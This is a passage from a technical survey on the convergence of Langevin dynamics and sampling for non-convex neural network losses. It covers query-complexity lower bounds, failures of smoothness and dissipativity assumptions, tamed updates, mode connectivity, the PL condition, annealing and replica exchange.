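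He and Zhang also compare sampling with finding a point where βF is within 1 of its minimum. When their product LM is of order d, optimisation needs d^Θ(d) times as many queries as sampling in the worst case, where d^Θ(d) means d raised to a power proportional to d. This gap is less surprising because a typical Boltzmann sample has βF about d/2 above the minimum, so the optimiser's target is about d/2 times stricter.

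Chak (2026), in *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling*, returns to losses that are strongly convex outside a ball of radius R. At a fixed temperature, the number of evaluations can be polynomial in all parameters if R is below c√d, but any algorithm may need exponentially many if R exceeds C√d, for constants c < C that depend on the curvatures. The polynomial method replaces the lowest part of the loss with a constant, which makes the loss convex. It then runs a Langevin-type sampler and corrects for the change by weighting the samples. As in the previous example, most of the probability lies outside the altered region when d is large, so the weights remain manageable.

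This advantage disappears at the temperatures needed for optimisation. Chak's condition for polynomial cost is

7√(βM) · R · (1 + M/μ)^(3/2) ≤ √(d − 1),

with M again the smoothness constant of the loss. Setting β = d/(2ε) makes both sides grow like √d. Since M/μ is at least 1, the condition then requires MR²/2 to be below about ε/390. But MR²/2 is the most by which the loss can differ from its value at the centre of the ball (where Chak assumes the gradient is zero). So the guarantee covers only losses whose non-convex part is too shallow to matter at an accuracy of ε.

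Chak proves that sampling can require exponentially many evaluations if the loss is assumed only to be dissipative, as in the 2017 theorem, even when it has a single minimum and no barriers. His loss is quadratic along every ray from the origin. Its curvature is m inside a cone around a hidden direction and at least 16m in most other directions, with a smooth transition at the cone's edge. The cone reaches 30 degrees from its axis and contains a fraction of order 2⁻ᵈ of all directions. But the lower curvature makes the bowl at least four times as wide there, which multiplies the volume by at least 4ᵈ, so the cone and its edge hold at least half the probability. A sampler has to find this cone among exponentially many possible ones. Chak's bound on the number of evaluations grows like 1.029ᵈ/√d, which gives about 40 billion for 1,000 parameters and 10¹²³ for 10,000.

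Chak's loss meets the conditions of the 2017 theorem, and its 1/λ grows exponentially with d. The 2017 estimate left open whether this could happen, because it is only an upper bound on 1/λ. For a loss of this form, changing β only rescales distances and leaves the decay rate λ/β the same, so cooling does not cause this growth.

Yet optimising this loss is easy. The gradient always pulls the parameters towards the origin, so gradient descent with a small step reaches the minimum quickly. A Langevin run that never finds the cone still settles at a mean excess loss of d/(2β), which is exactly the mean excess under the Boltzmann distribution. The spectral gap is tiny because it also measures how long runs take to find the cone, which has no effect on the average loss.

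### The cost of a small log-Sobolev constant

The upper bounds on the number of steps all contain some power of 1/α. Zhou and Suzuki (2026), in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, show that at least the first power is unavoidable in general. In the worst case, any sampler needs

Ω(βM/α)

queries to come within a total variation distance of 0.1. The best known samplers come close to this, with an extra factor of about d^(1/5). The result holds even if the sampler knows the minimiser and starts from a distribution whose density is nowhere more than four times that of the target.

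The hard targets are Gaussians with extra probability in two small, opposite caps of directions. An ordinary Gaussian sample falls into the caps with probability of order α/(βM), but the target puts more than 55 per cent of its probability there. Outside the caps, the loss and its gradient are the same as for the ordinary Gaussian, so a sampler has to find the caps by chance.

The theorem requires d to be at least of order log²(βM/α). For a given d, it therefore covers values of βM/α up to about exp(c√d) for some constant c, and the resulting bound can grow at that rate, which is faster than any polynomial in d but slower than an exponential. The bound also applies only to the hardest target for a given α. For Chak's cone, for example, α must be tiny, yet the loss is easy to minimise.

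For strongly convex losses, the number of parameters, d, matters far less. Zhou and Suzuki prove that sampling needs at least exp(Ω(log^(1/3) d)) queries when the largest curvature is twice the smallest. This bound grows faster than any power of log d, but more slowly than any power of d. A sampler that is given the minimiser can succeed with d^o(1) queries, which also grows more slowly than any power of d. Minimising such losses to a fixed accuracy takes a number of queries that doesn't depend on d.

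### Training small networks exactly

These bounds assume that an algorithm can learn about the loss only by querying it at individual points. A training algorithm also has the architecture and all n examples, and could in principle use them to locate the minimum. So the query bounds do not rule out a fast method for training networks.

Computational complexity theory gives a different kind of evidence. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network with only three neurons can be NP-complete. Their network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron, and each outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The task is to decide whether any choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. If an algorithm could always do this in time polynomial in the number of inputs and examples, every problem in the class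 NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

The proof turns instances of another hard problem into training sets, so it shows that some training sets are hard but leaves open whether ordinary ones are. It also fixes the network at three neurons. A larger network may fit the same examples in many ways, and finding one of them can be much easier than deciding whether three neurons are enough. The proof also uses threshold neurons, which make the loss jump between values. The loss therefore has no useful gradient, and the theory of Langevin dynamics does not cover it.

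### From worst cases to typical networks

Chak notes that his lower bounds limit what one can conclude from general assumptions about a loss, and that efficient algorithms may still exist for any particular loss. The hidden-ball argument has the same limitation. Its loss is exactly flat almost everywhere, so a query doesn't reveal the direction of the minimum. In a neural network, the gradient at a random starting point usually isn't zero, and gradient descent lowers the loss from the first steps.

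The exponent d/2 in the query bound also reflects the shape of the minimum. Apart from constants raised to the power d, the bound (MR²/ε)^(d/2) is the inverse of the fraction of the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum. If the minimum is degenerate, that fraction shrinks only like ε^ℓ, where ℓ can be much smaller than d/2. Even a blind search would then need fewer queries, but still far too many when ℓ is in the hundreds of thousands.

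For a regular loss with a million parameters and an excess loss ε of 0.01, the exponent dΔ/(2ε) is 50 million times the barrier height Δ. To keep the exponent below 20, every barrier a run must cross has to be lower than 4 × 10⁻⁷. If noisy training reaches this excess loss within a million steps, either the barriers on its route are extremely low or training reached a low loss long before the parameters could settle into the Boltzmann distribution.

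## How neural network losses differ from those the theorem covers

The 2017 theorem does not apply to most neural network losses, regardless of barriers. Their gradients grow too fast to meet the smoothness condition, dissipativity can fail, and without weight decay the Boltzmann distribution may not exist. Most of these problems occur even in a network with two parameters.

### Losses that stay low out to infinity

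Let the network multiply its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, so that f = w₂w₁x, and suppose it has to output 1 for the single example x = 1. Half the squared error is

F(w) = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2.

A linear network with two weights and output w₁w₂x can have the loss F = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Multiplying w₁ by a nonzero constant and dividing w₂ by it leaves the output unchanged, so the minima form an unbounded hyperbola, w₁w₂ = 1. Integrating exp(−βF) over w₂ gives √(2π/β)/|w₁|, and the integral of 1/|w₁| over all w₁ is infinite. The normalising constant Z is therefore infinite at every temperature, and there is no Boltzmann distribution. Each neuron in a ReLU network has the same rescaling symmetry for positive constants, because max(cu, 0) = c·max(u, 0) when c is positive.

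A second problem is that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, can lack a global minimiser. With one weight w and one example whose correct answer is "positive", the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches it. As a result, exp(−βF) tends to 1 rather than 0 as w grows.

Limiting a network's outputs does not make the integral of exp(−βF) finite. Lytras and colleagues examine nanochat, a small language model in the style of GPT-2, which keeps every output score between −τ and τ for a fixed τ. Its loss F therefore lies between 0 and log V + 2τ for all parameters, where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. So exp(−βF) never falls below a positive constant, and its integral over parameter space is infinite.

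*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) restores the Boltzmann distribution by adding weight decay to a non-negative loss. The penalty is wᵀΛw/(2β), where Λ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The Boltzmann density is then proportional to exp(−β × original loss) times a Gaussian density, and this product always has a finite integral because the original loss is non-negative. The paper also proves that solutions of the Langevin equation do not escape to infinity in finite time, which the formula for the density alone does not guarantee.

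The penalty changes the problem, though. In the two-parameter example, adding (γ/2)‖w‖² with γ below 1 leaves only two global minimisers, w₁ = w₂ = ±√(1 − γ). At both, the network outputs 1 − γ instead of 1.

### Gradients that grow faster than the parameters

With weight decay, this small network is dissipative. Writing p for w₁w₂,

⟨w, ∇F(w)⟩ = 2p(p − 1) + γ‖w‖² ≥ γ‖w‖² − 1/2.

The smoothness condition still fails because the two layers multiply each other, so no single constant M can bound the curvature everywhere. At w₁ = w₂ = s, each entry of the gradient is s³ − s, apart from the penalty, so the gradient grows cubically for large s. The curvature across the hyperbola at (c, 1/c) is c² + 1/c², which is about 10,000 for c = 100 and grows without limit as c increases.

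Large gradients can make the updates explode. Gradient descent with step size 0.1, started at w₁ = w₂ = 10, moves both parameters to −89, then to about 70,000, then to about −3.5 × 10¹³. With a step size of 0.001 and w₁ = w₂, this happens only when the parameters start beyond about 45. A normal run would hardly ever reach such values, but Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a few runs eventually do, and their errors are large enough to dominate any average. Hutzenthaler and co-authors proved in 2011 that, for equations of this kind, the mean squared error of the usual step-by-step approximation can go to infinity even over a fixed time. Exploding updates are therefore a bigger problem for the proofs, which use such averages, than for an ordinary training run.

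The proven bounds grow faster with the parameters' size in deeper networks. For networks with n hidden layers and a smooth, bounded activation, *Taming neural networks with TUSLA* (Lovas, Lytras and colleagues, 2020) bounds the local smoothness constant by a multiple of the (2n + 1)-th power of the parameters' size. For nanochat, the bound that Lytras and colleagues prove on negative curvature grows like (1 + ‖w‖) to the power 146 with 12 layers and 290 with 24. These are upper bounds, so the actual growth may be much slower.

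Weight decay does not always supply dissipativity either. The earlier derivation assumed that the gradient of the unpenalised error is bounded, which is false in a single-neuron counterexample given by Lovas and colleagues. In a version with simpler numbers, the neuron outputs w₂ arctan(w₁ − 11), the target is 0, and the loss is the squared output plus 0.01‖w‖². At w₁ = 10, the inner product ⟨w, ∇F(w)⟩ is about 2 − 6.6w₂², which falls without limit as w₂ grows. Gradient descent therefore pushes the parameters outwards at points arbitrarily far from the origin. The Boltzmann distribution still exists, since the loss is at least 0.01‖w‖², but the proof also needs dissipativity to control the updates.

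### Tamed updates

One reply is to limit the length of each step. In its simplest form, a tamed Langevin update is

W(k+1) = W(k) − η∇F/(1 + √η‖∇F‖) + √(2η/β) ξ(k).

Taming leaves small gradients almost unchanged and limits the gradient part of each step to a length of at most √η. From w₁ = w₂ = 10 with η = 0.1, the first step now takes both weights to about 9.8 instead of −89. Gradient clipping, which is standard in deep learning, also shortens long steps, but it requires a threshold. Lytras and colleagues point out that where clipping is active, the change it makes to the gradient does not shrink with the step size, whereas the error from taming vanishes as η goes to zero.

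Lovas and colleagues divide the gradient by 1 + √η‖w‖²ʳ instead, and add a penalty proportional to ‖w‖^(2r+2) to guarantee dissipativity. For n hidden layers, their theory requires the penalty's power to be at least 2n + 6, which is 26 for ten layers. They tested the method on two functions of one parameter, starting at 1,000, far from the minimum at 0.1. Plain SGLD diverged within five steps on both. Adam, a popular optimiser, succeeded on the function that grows like the fourth power but not on the one that grows like the 52nd. The tamed method converged on both. Both functions are convex, so they test stability but not escape from local minima.

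Taming does not remove the exponential mixing time. Lovas and colleagues write that their constants depend exponentially on d, a dependence that comes from the result they use for the Langevin equation itself. In *Taming under isoperimetry*, Lytras and Sabanis (2023) obtain a log-Sobolev constant independent of d when the loss includes a higher-order penalty. The rate of Lytras and colleagues is independent of d only if their other constants are too, and for a real network those constants depend on depth and width.

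For the 12-layer version of nanochat, the penalty that Lytras and colleagues use to verify their conditions is γ‖w‖¹⁴⁹. A network with 100 million weights of typical size 0.02 has ‖w‖ = 200, and 200¹⁴⁹ is about 10³⁴³, so γ must be below 10⁻³⁴³ to keep the penalty below 1. With γ = 1, the penalty would force ‖w‖ down to about 1, and a typical weight to 0.0001. Their formula for the largest negative curvature of the penalised loss contains (1/γ)¹⁴⁶. For γ = 10⁻³⁴³, the formula gives a value above 10⁴⁹⁰⁰⁰, even if the other constants equal 1. This value enters the exponent of their bound on the convergence time, so the guaranteed time is the exponential of a number with more than 49,000 digits.

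Their theory also allows the slope of the loss to jump up, but not down, because it assumes that adding a large enough quadratic makes the loss convex. They list ReLU among the cases covered, but the loss (1 − max(w, 0))²/2 has slope 0 just below w = 0 and slope −1 just above it, and adding a quadratic cannot remove this downward jump. Nanochat avoids the problem by using squared ReLU, whose slope has no jumps.

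In their training runs, Lytras and colleagues replaced the high-order penalty with ordinary weight decay and averaged the gradients over recent steps. They compared their method with two leading optimisers, AdamW and Muon, by the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text. With 12 layers, the best scores were 0.8163 for their method, 0.8199 for Muon and 0.8254 for AdamW. With 24 layers, Muon did best at 0.7067, followed by their method at 0.7133 and AdamW at 0.7167. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.0008.

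The method is clearly competitive, but Langevin dynamics probably contributes little to its success. The noise is missing, and the method also includes a "boosting" factor, introduced by Lim and Sabanis, that enlarges small gradient entries. At a step size of 0.01 and the final setting of this factor, gradient entries of 0.001 and 0.000001 both become about 0.1. The update then depends on little more than the sign of each entry, as in several successful optimisers that inject no noise.

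### The excess loss at β = n

Even for a loss that met every condition, the temperature would be a problem. Take an image classifier with 11 million parameters, about the size of the standard network ResNet-18, and the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 data set. At β = n = 50,000, the temperature of a Bayesian posterior, the mean excess loss by the quadratic formula is

d/(2β) = 11,000,000/100,000 = 110.

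Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The general bound of Raginsky and colleagues is even larger than d/(2β). The guarantee is therefore uninformative, however many steps are run. Reducing d/(2β) to 0.01 would require a β of 550 million, which is 11,000 times the number of training examples.

A real posterior sample need not be this bad. With weight decay, much of the 110 can come from the penalty rather than from the error on the data. One can also bound that error directly. Write the penalised Boltzmann distribution as π ∝ exp(−βE)p₀, where E is the loss without the penalty and p₀ is the Gaussian density that the penalty contributes. Among all densities p, π minimises

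E_p[E] + D(p‖p₀)/β.

Choosing p = p₀ shows that the average error under π is no higher than under p₀. If p₀ is also the distribution of the initial weights, as in Tsipory and colleagues, the average error of Boltzmann samples is no higher than that of untrained networks.

That is far better than 110 but is still uninformative about training. A stronger guarantee requires information about the network, such as that its learning coefficient is small. At β = 50,000, the coefficient would have to be about 500 to give an excess of 0.01, whereas d/2 is 5.5 million.

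### Reordered neurons and the spectral gap

Even if the Boltzmann distribution exists and β is large enough, the spectral gap can be a misleading measure of how hard optimisation is, because it also reflects movement between different parameter settings that define the same network.

The two-parameter network with weight decay has two global minimisers, which differ only in the signs of both weights. Any path between them passes through a point where w₁w₂ = 0, and the loss there is at least 1/2. The barrier is therefore (1 − γ)²/2, or 0.49 for γ = 0.01. At β = 100, a crossing takes a time of order e⁴⁹, about 10²¹, and the spectral gap is correspondingly small. But both minimisers compute the same function, so a run can reach the lowest loss without ever crossing.

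In a larger network, the main symmetry of this kind is reordering the neurons within a hidden layer. Exchanging two neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. A layer of N neurons has N! equivalent orderings, which is about 10¹¹⁶⁶ for N = 512. With an activation such as tanh, reversing the signs of all weights into and out of a neuron also leaves predictions unchanged, which multiplies the number of equivalent settings by 2ᴺ.

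Averaging over all reorderings of the neurons removes these symmetries from the calculation. Let p be the density of a population of runs, and let p̄ be its average over these reorderings. The loss is the same for every ordering, so p and p̄ have the same mean loss. Reordering also preserves distances, so p̄ satisfies the same Fokker–Planck equation as p. The relevant rate therefore comes from a restricted gap, defined like λ but using only functions g that take the same value at all equivalent orderings. This restricted gap is never smaller than λ and can be exponentially larger. In the two-parameter example, the slowest function is close to −1 in one valley and +1 in the other. It is excluded from the restricted gap's definition because it takes different values at equivalent parameters.

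Mixing is slow because of the barrier to swapping two neurons, not because of the number of possible orderings. If random swaps were easy, about (N/2) log N of them would thoroughly shuffle a layer of N neurons, as with a pack of cards. For N = 512, that is about 1,600 swaps.

Sometimes no barrier separates different orderings of the same neurons. Suppose a layer has a spare neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. Its incoming weights can change without affecting the loss until they match those of another neuron, A. A's outgoing weights can then move gradually to the spare neuron, with the sum of the two neurons' outgoing weights held constant, until A becomes the spare. Repeating these steps can produce any ordering without changing the loss, although weight decay would still add a small barrier.

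A large spectral gap can also be misleading, because it is useful only at a temperature where typical samples have a low loss. As β falls towards zero with the Gaussian p₀ held fixed, the Boltzmann distribution approaches p₀, and its spectral gap tends to the smallest entry of Λ. If that entry is large, mixing is fast, but the samples are untrained networks.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

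Experiments on trained networks suggest that many minima that look separate are connected. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points. They joined each pair by a path with a single bend, then adjusted the bend to lower the average loss along the path. Training and test accuracy stayed nearly constant along the resulting paths. The same year, Draxler and colleagues found similar paths for ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by adapting a method that chemists use to find the lowest-energy route between two arrangements of atoms.

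Error is usually much higher along the straight line between two independently trained networks, whose midpoint averages the weights of unrelated neurons. Frankle and colleagues reported in 2020 that this barrier disappears if the two networks share the early part of training. They trained one network, copied it, and continued training the two copies with different random minibatches. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, sharing the first 3 per cent of training was enough to keep the error nearly constant along the line. For ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet data set, it took about 20 per cent.

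Reordering neurons can also remove the loss barrier between two networks that share no training. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to match those of another as closely as possible. For two independently trained ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10, this removed the barrier on the straight line between them when the layers were 32 times wider than usual, but not at the normal width.

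Jordan and colleagues showed in the same year that averaging also weakens the activations. Rescaling the activations after matching the neurons reduced the remaining barrier by 90 per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 74 per cent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The rescaled networks no longer lie exactly on the straight line.

For Langevin dynamics, each of these paths gives an upper limit on the barrier between the two networks it connects, so a path with low loss throughout shows that the barrier is low. A high loss on the straight line does not show that the valleys are separate, since a curved path may avoid the high loss.

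How low a barrier along the path must be for Langevin dynamics to cross it in reasonable time depends on β. At β = 50,000, a rise of 0.01 multiplies the crossing time by e⁵⁰⁰, and only barriers below 0.0004 keep the factor under e²⁰. At the β of 550 million needed for d/(2β) = 0.01, that limit falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. A path that looks flat on a graph of the loss may therefore be impassable at these temperatures. However, typical Boltzmann samples lie above the floor of the valley, so a small rise along the floor need not slow the dynamics. The width of the low-loss region around the path then matters as much as the path's height, and the loss along a one-dimensional path does not show that width.

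The experiments also start from trained networks, so they give no information about regions where training would get stuck or about the route from a random start to a good solution.

### What samplers reach in practice

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues made the most computationally intensive attempt to sample the posterior of a modern network. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the parameters a random momentum, follows their motion for many small steps and then accepts or rejects the end point. They computed every gradient on the full training set, using 512 specialised processor cores. For a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, each new sample took about 70,000 gradient evaluations. Three chains of a few hundred samples each took about 60 million passes over the data, whereas ordinary training takes a few hundred passes.

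The test for mixing compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. The chains' predictions largely agreed. Most individual weights also showed no sign of poor mixing, but some differed strongly between chains. We would expect this if the chains had settled into different but equivalent parts of the parameter space, but the predictions could also agree because all three chains missed the same region.

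The samples also performed far better than the quadratic formula suggests. For this network at β = n, the formula gives d/(2β) ≈ 3, which is worse than uniform guessing, but the samples' averaged predictions classified about 90 per cent of test images correctly.

Such runs cannot establish that the spectral gap λ is large. Because λ is a minimum over all functions g, each quantity recorded along a run gives only an upper bound on it. A slowly changing weight shows that the gap is small, but even if the predictions change quickly, some unrecorded quantity may change more slowly. By the symmetry argument, the slowest quantity may have no effect on the predictions.

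Later work mostly avoids needing one chain to visit every mode. In 2024, Sommer and colleagues started many shorter chains from separately trained networks and combined their samples. In this approach, ordinary optimisation finds the low-loss regions, and the sampler only explores around each one.

Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that the existing global guarantees rest on assumptions that degenerate neural network losses are unlikely to meet. They propose judging samplers instead by how well they explore the neighbourhood of one trained solution. A penalty keeps the sampler near that solution, which supplies the pull towards a centre that the original loss may lack, and the sampler no longer has to cross between distant valleys. However, the result describes only the region that training reached, so a sampler could pass the test perfectly at a solution whose loss is far above the global minimum.

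## Losses and algorithms for which barriers matter less

The guarantees are useful only if the spectral gap λ stays reasonably large at the β that a low loss requires. Researchers have tried to achieve this by altering or restricting the loss, and by changing the dynamics. Several of the resulting bounds do not depend explicitly on the number of parameters, d, but most of these still depend on it through another constant or through the required β.

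### Smoothing the loss

Raginsky and colleagues illustrated what a bound independent of d could look like by replacing the loss F with

F̃(w) = −(1/β) log ∫ exp( −βF(v) − (βγ/2)‖v − w‖² ) dv,

where the integral runs over the ball ‖v‖ ≤ R. One can sample from the Boltzmann distribution of F̃ in two stages. Draw v from the Boltzmann distribution of F within the ball, then add Gaussian noise with variance 1/(βγ) in each coordinate. The noise fills in the space between valleys, and the gap satisfies

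1/λ ≤ exp(4βγR²)/(βγ),

however many local minima F has in the ball.

The bound is exponential in β, although it does not contain d. With γ = R = 1 and β = d/(2ε), the exponent is 200d for an excess loss ε of 0.01. A smaller γ lowers the exponent but adds more noise. Keeping the exponent at 20 requires a noise variance of R²/5 per coordinate. In 1,000 dimensions, this noise moves v by about 14R, far outside the ball, so a sample from the smoothed distribution usually has a high original loss.

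Smoothing also makes the gradient harder to compute. Differentiating F̃ gives

∇F̃(w) = γ(w − v̄(w)),

where v̄(w) is the average of v under the density proportional to the integrand. Each gradient therefore requires a sampling run of its own. If γ exceeds the smoothness constant M, the integrand has a single peak and this run is easy, but the exponent in the bound is then above 4βMR². With a smaller γ, the barriers of F can remain in the integrand. Entropy-SGD, a related method that Chaudhari and colleagues proposed in 2016, estimates v̄(w) with a short run of SGLD. The bound on λ does not count the cost of these inner runs, so smoothing moves the difficulty rather than removing it.

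### Minima that form one connected surface

Barriers cannot trap a run if all the minima are connected. Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures*, study losses that satisfy a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality near their minima,

‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ ν(F(w) − F*),

for some ν > 0. Near the minima, the gradient can then be small only where the loss is nearly minimal. They also assume that the minima lie in a bounded region and that every other point with zero gradient is a strict local maximum, which rules out saddles. In two or more dimensions, these conditions force the minima to form a single connected surface S, smooth and without edges.

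For example, the loss F(w) = ‖w‖³/3 − ‖w‖²/2 has its minima on the sphere ‖w‖ = 1 and a local maximum at the origin. A straight path between opposite minima raises the loss by 1/6, but a run can move between them along the sphere without raising it.

If S is not a single point, then for large enough β

λ ≥ C · λ₁(S),

where C does not depend on β and λ₁(S) is the spectral gap of pure diffusion on the surface. The differences from the Boltzmann distribution decay at the rate λ/β, so the mixing time grows roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially.

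The first step of the proof uses the Lyapunov function exp(βF/2) to show that the gradient quickly brings distant runs back to a tube around S, whose radius is proportional to 1/√β. The loss rises quadratically away from S, so βF varies by only a bounded amount inside the tube, and the Boltzmann distribution there is close to uniform. The second step treats the tube as a product of the surface S and a small ball. Runs spread quickly across the ball, so for large β the slower diffusion along the surface determines the gap.

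The constant C can still depend heavily on d. It contains the factor exp(−16LT/ν²), where L bounds the curvature near S and T bounds the sum of the d second derivatives of F over a large region. In the sphere example, this sum is −d at the origin, so the factor is at most e^(−16d). For ten parameters, the guaranteed gap is below 10⁻⁶⁹. The true gap approaches λ₁(S) = d − 1 = 9 as β grows, so the exponential factor in this example comes from the proof. The theorem removes the exponential dependence on β but does not determine how the gap depends on d for other losses.

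Nobody has verified the theorem's conditions for a realistic network. Earlier work established local PL inequalities for some networks with many more parameters than examples, but the theorem also restricts the loss outside those regions. Even the two-parameter network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 violates this restriction, since its minima form two unbounded curves with a saddle between them. Weight decay bounds the minima but reduces them to two isolated points. Gong and colleagues note that they could allow saddles with a downhill direction if the minima were known to be connected. The low-loss paths between trained networks make it plausible that the minima are connected, but they do not show that the minima form a smooth surface.

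If only the loss matters, the runs need not spread over the surface. Fornasier, Sun and Ward (2025), in *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions*, start from the equation

d E[F]/dt = −E‖∇F‖² + (1/β) E[ΔF],

where ΔF is the sum of the second derivatives. If the PL inequality holds everywhere and ΔF never exceeds a constant K, the excess loss falls exponentially at rate ν to at most K/(βν). This holds even if the Boltzmann distribution does not exist. In that case, the runs first approach the minima and then drift along them without ever settling.

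For linear regression with n examples and more parameters than examples, K/(βν) equals n/(2β) if the data constrain all n directions equally strongly. Here n replaces d because the remaining directions are flat. However, assuming that a PL inequality holds everywhere rules out barriers, because every point with zero gradient is then a global minimum. Fornasier and colleagues also prove a local version for runs in a ball where the inequality holds.

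### Two-layer networks with strong weight decay

Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size*, prove convergence to the Boltzmann distribution for two-layer networks of any width, on any bounded data set. They train only the first layer, use a smooth, bounded activation and add weight decay (γ/2)‖W‖². For an activation with slope at most 1, such as tanh, and squared loss, γ has to exceed

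2B²‖a‖²,

where B is the largest length of an input and a is the vector of fixed outer weights. For cross-entropy, a quarter of this is enough. The width does not appear in the formula, but if every outer weight equals 1, then ‖a‖² is the width.

The proof shows that β‖∇F‖² − ΔF tends to infinity far from the origin for every β > 0, which ensures a Poincaré inequality with some finite constant 1/λ. But this condition concerns only distant parameters, so it doesn't describe the barriers between minima. Kumar and colleagues' bound on the number of steps for the last iterate grows like 1/λ², and they call bounding 1/λ for these losses "a very challenging question". Any exponential dependence on d or β is therefore contained in 1/λ.

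In one natural case, the penalty removes the barriers. For a tanh network with N neurons, outer weights of ±1/√N, inputs of length at most 1 and targets between −1 and 1, the threshold for γ is 2. The curvature of the squared error is never below −0.77(1 + 1/√N), which is at least −1.54, so the penalised loss is convex for every width.

Smaller outer weights lower the threshold, and the loss may then remain non-convex. The result holds for any width, but with this much weight decay the network cannot fit its training data closely. At any point where the gradient of the loss vanishes, the penalty's gradient, of size γ‖W‖, must balance the gradient of the squared error, which is at most B‖a‖ times the root-mean-square error. Since a tanh network's outputs are at most B‖a‖‖W‖, a γ of at least 2B²‖a‖² limits the outputs at such a point to half the root-mean-square error. That error is therefore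 at least two thirds of what a network that always outputs zero would have.

### Penalties that grow from one coordinate to the next

Ordinary weight decay treats all parameters alike. Muzellec, Sato and colleagues (2020), in *Dimension-free convergence rates for gradient Langevin dynamics in RKHS*, instead use a penalty that grows with a coordinate's position in a list,

(γ/2) Σ k²w_k²,

and allow the list to be infinite. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior in which coordinate k has variance 1/(βγk²). These variances add up to only π²/(6βγ), whereas with ordinary weight decay they add up to d/(βγ). The noise therefore cannot carry the parameters far from the origin, however many coordinates there are. Because the penalty is so steep in the later coordinates, the algorithm applies it implicitly, which amounts to dividing coordinate k by 1 + ηγk² at each step.

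A quadratic example shows what replaces d. If the unpenalised loss has curvature M in every direction, coordinate k adds M/(2β(M + γk²)) to its mean. Adding up all coordinates gives d_eff/(2β), with an effective dimension of

d_eff = Σ M/(M + γk²) ≈ (π/2)√(M/γ)

when γ is much smaller than M. With M = 1 and γ = 0.0001, infinitely many coordinates count as about 157. The formula leaves out the penalty itself, which still adds up to 1/(2β) per coordinate and would be infinite here. Accordingly, the guarantee of Muzellec and colleagues concerns the unpenalised loss. They also assume that the penalty hardly raises the lowest loss one can reach.

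Barriers remain a problem, because adding coordinates with tiny variances does not make a double well in the first coordinate easier to cross. In the quadratic example, reaching an excess loss of 0.01 requires β ≈ 7,850, and at this β a barrier of 0.1 multiplies the crossing time by e⁷⁸⁵. The theory also requires either bounded gradients or a penalty with curvature above M in every direction, and such a penalty makes the whole loss convex.

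Suzuki (2020, *Generalization bound of globally optimal non-convex neural network training*) applies the method to networks and obtains a convergence rate that does not depend on their size. He describes training as learning a map from each neuron's initial weights to its trained weights. A finite network is the special case with finitely many starting points. The penalty favours smooth maps, so neurons with similar initial weights tend to move together, and the injected noise becomes correlated between them. Suzuki argues that this is more realistic than independent noise, because minibatch noise is strongly correlated between neurons.

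Standard SGLD has no such ordering of directions. The theory also requires the curvature of the unpenalised loss to decline faster than 1/√k along the ordering. The method replaces d with an effective dimension by assuming that only a limited number of directions matter much. A network trained with ordinary weight decay does not automatically satisfy this assumption.

### Slow cooling

Annealing starts with strong noise and gradually reduces it. Early on, runs cross barriers easily, and later they settle near minima. The proofs mentioned earlier require β to grow only logarithmically, as

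β(t) = (log t)/c.

At inverse temperature β, runs cross the largest barrier, of height Δ, at a rate of order exp(−βΔ). Under the schedule β = (log t)/c, this rate is of order t^(−Δ/c) at time t. Its integral from t = 1 to infinity diverges if c ≥ Δ and converges if c < Δ. If it converges, some runs never leave a valley that doesn't contain the global minimum.

With c at least Δ, reaching a given β takes time at least exp(βΔ), the same exponential as for a single barrier crossing at that temperature.

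Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Global Convergence of Third-Order Langevin Dynamics for Non-Convex Optimization via Simulated Annealing*, give a rate for this kind of schedule. The probability that the excess loss is above ε falls roughly like t^(−r), where

r = min( ε/c, (1 − Δ/c)/2 ).

The best choice is c = Δ + 2ε, which gives r = ε/(Δ + 2ε). For Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, r is 1/12, so dividing the failure probability by ten takes 10¹² times as long.

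The exponent r does not contain d, but the rate cannot describe the dynamics until β is large enough for Boltzmann samples to have an excess below ε. Near a quadratic minimum, this requires β to be about d/(2ε). The schedule reaches that value at t = exp(cd/(2ε)), which is e^(6d) in the example, so for fixed c and ε the time at which the rate starts to apply grows exponentially with d.

Practitioners cool much faster than this. Fast cooling works when runs are already more likely to be in the right valleys at a temperature where they can still cross between valleys, as in the sum of a hundred double wells. If the deep valley becomes likely only at temperatures too low for runs to cross the barriers, fast cooling leaves most runs in the wrong valley.

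### Replica exchange

Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, keeps all the temperatures in use at once. It runs K copies of the model at inverse temperatures β₁ < β₂ < … < β_K. The hot copies cross barriers and the cold ones explore the bottoms of valleys. The algorithm repeats two steps:

- Each copy follows Langevin dynamics at its own temperature for a while.
- The algorithm picks two neighbouring temperatures, hot and cold, and exchanges the parameters of their copies with probability min(1, exp((β_cold − β_hot)(F_cold − F_hot))).

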